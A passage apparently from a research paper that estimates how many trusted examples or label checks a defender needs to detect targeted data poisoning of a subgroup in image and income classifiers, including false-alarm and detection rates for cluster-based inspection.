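| Trusted examples | Group of 1% | Group of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

These are the chances for one particular group. If a data set had 100 groups of equal size, a defender would need about 520 random examples on average to get at least one from each.

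One example is rarely enough outside the theorem's simplified setting, because real groups vary and the defender has to estimate error rates. Suppose the defender verifies ten test examples from each of 100 groups and investigates any group with at least five errors. If the normal error rate is 10%, at least one unpoisoned group will cause a false alarm 15% of the time. If an attack raises one group's error rate to 50%, the defender will notice it only 62% of the time. Some rare groups also have high error rates without any attack, which would cause more false alarms.

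Inspecting training labels could work better. At $\rho=1$, half of the labels in the attacked group are false, so the chance that ten randomly chosen examples from the group are all correctly labeled is 0.1%. At $\rho=0.5$, it is 1.7%. A defender could divide the training data into 100 clusters, check ten examples from each, and look more closely at any cluster with several wrong labels. This would take 1,000 checks, about as many examples as some existing defenses require, but spread across every cluster.

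These odds assume that the defender's clusters match the attacker's group. Suppose the group has 40 genuine members and 40 poison points but lies within a cluster with 160 other images. Then only one label in six is false, and a sample of ten would contain no poison about 16% of the time.

The inspector must also be able to recognize a false label. This is usually easy for a photograph of a van and harder for an ambiguous image. In the income data, a false label can't be recognized from a person's record alone, so the defender would have to check the person's income against another source.
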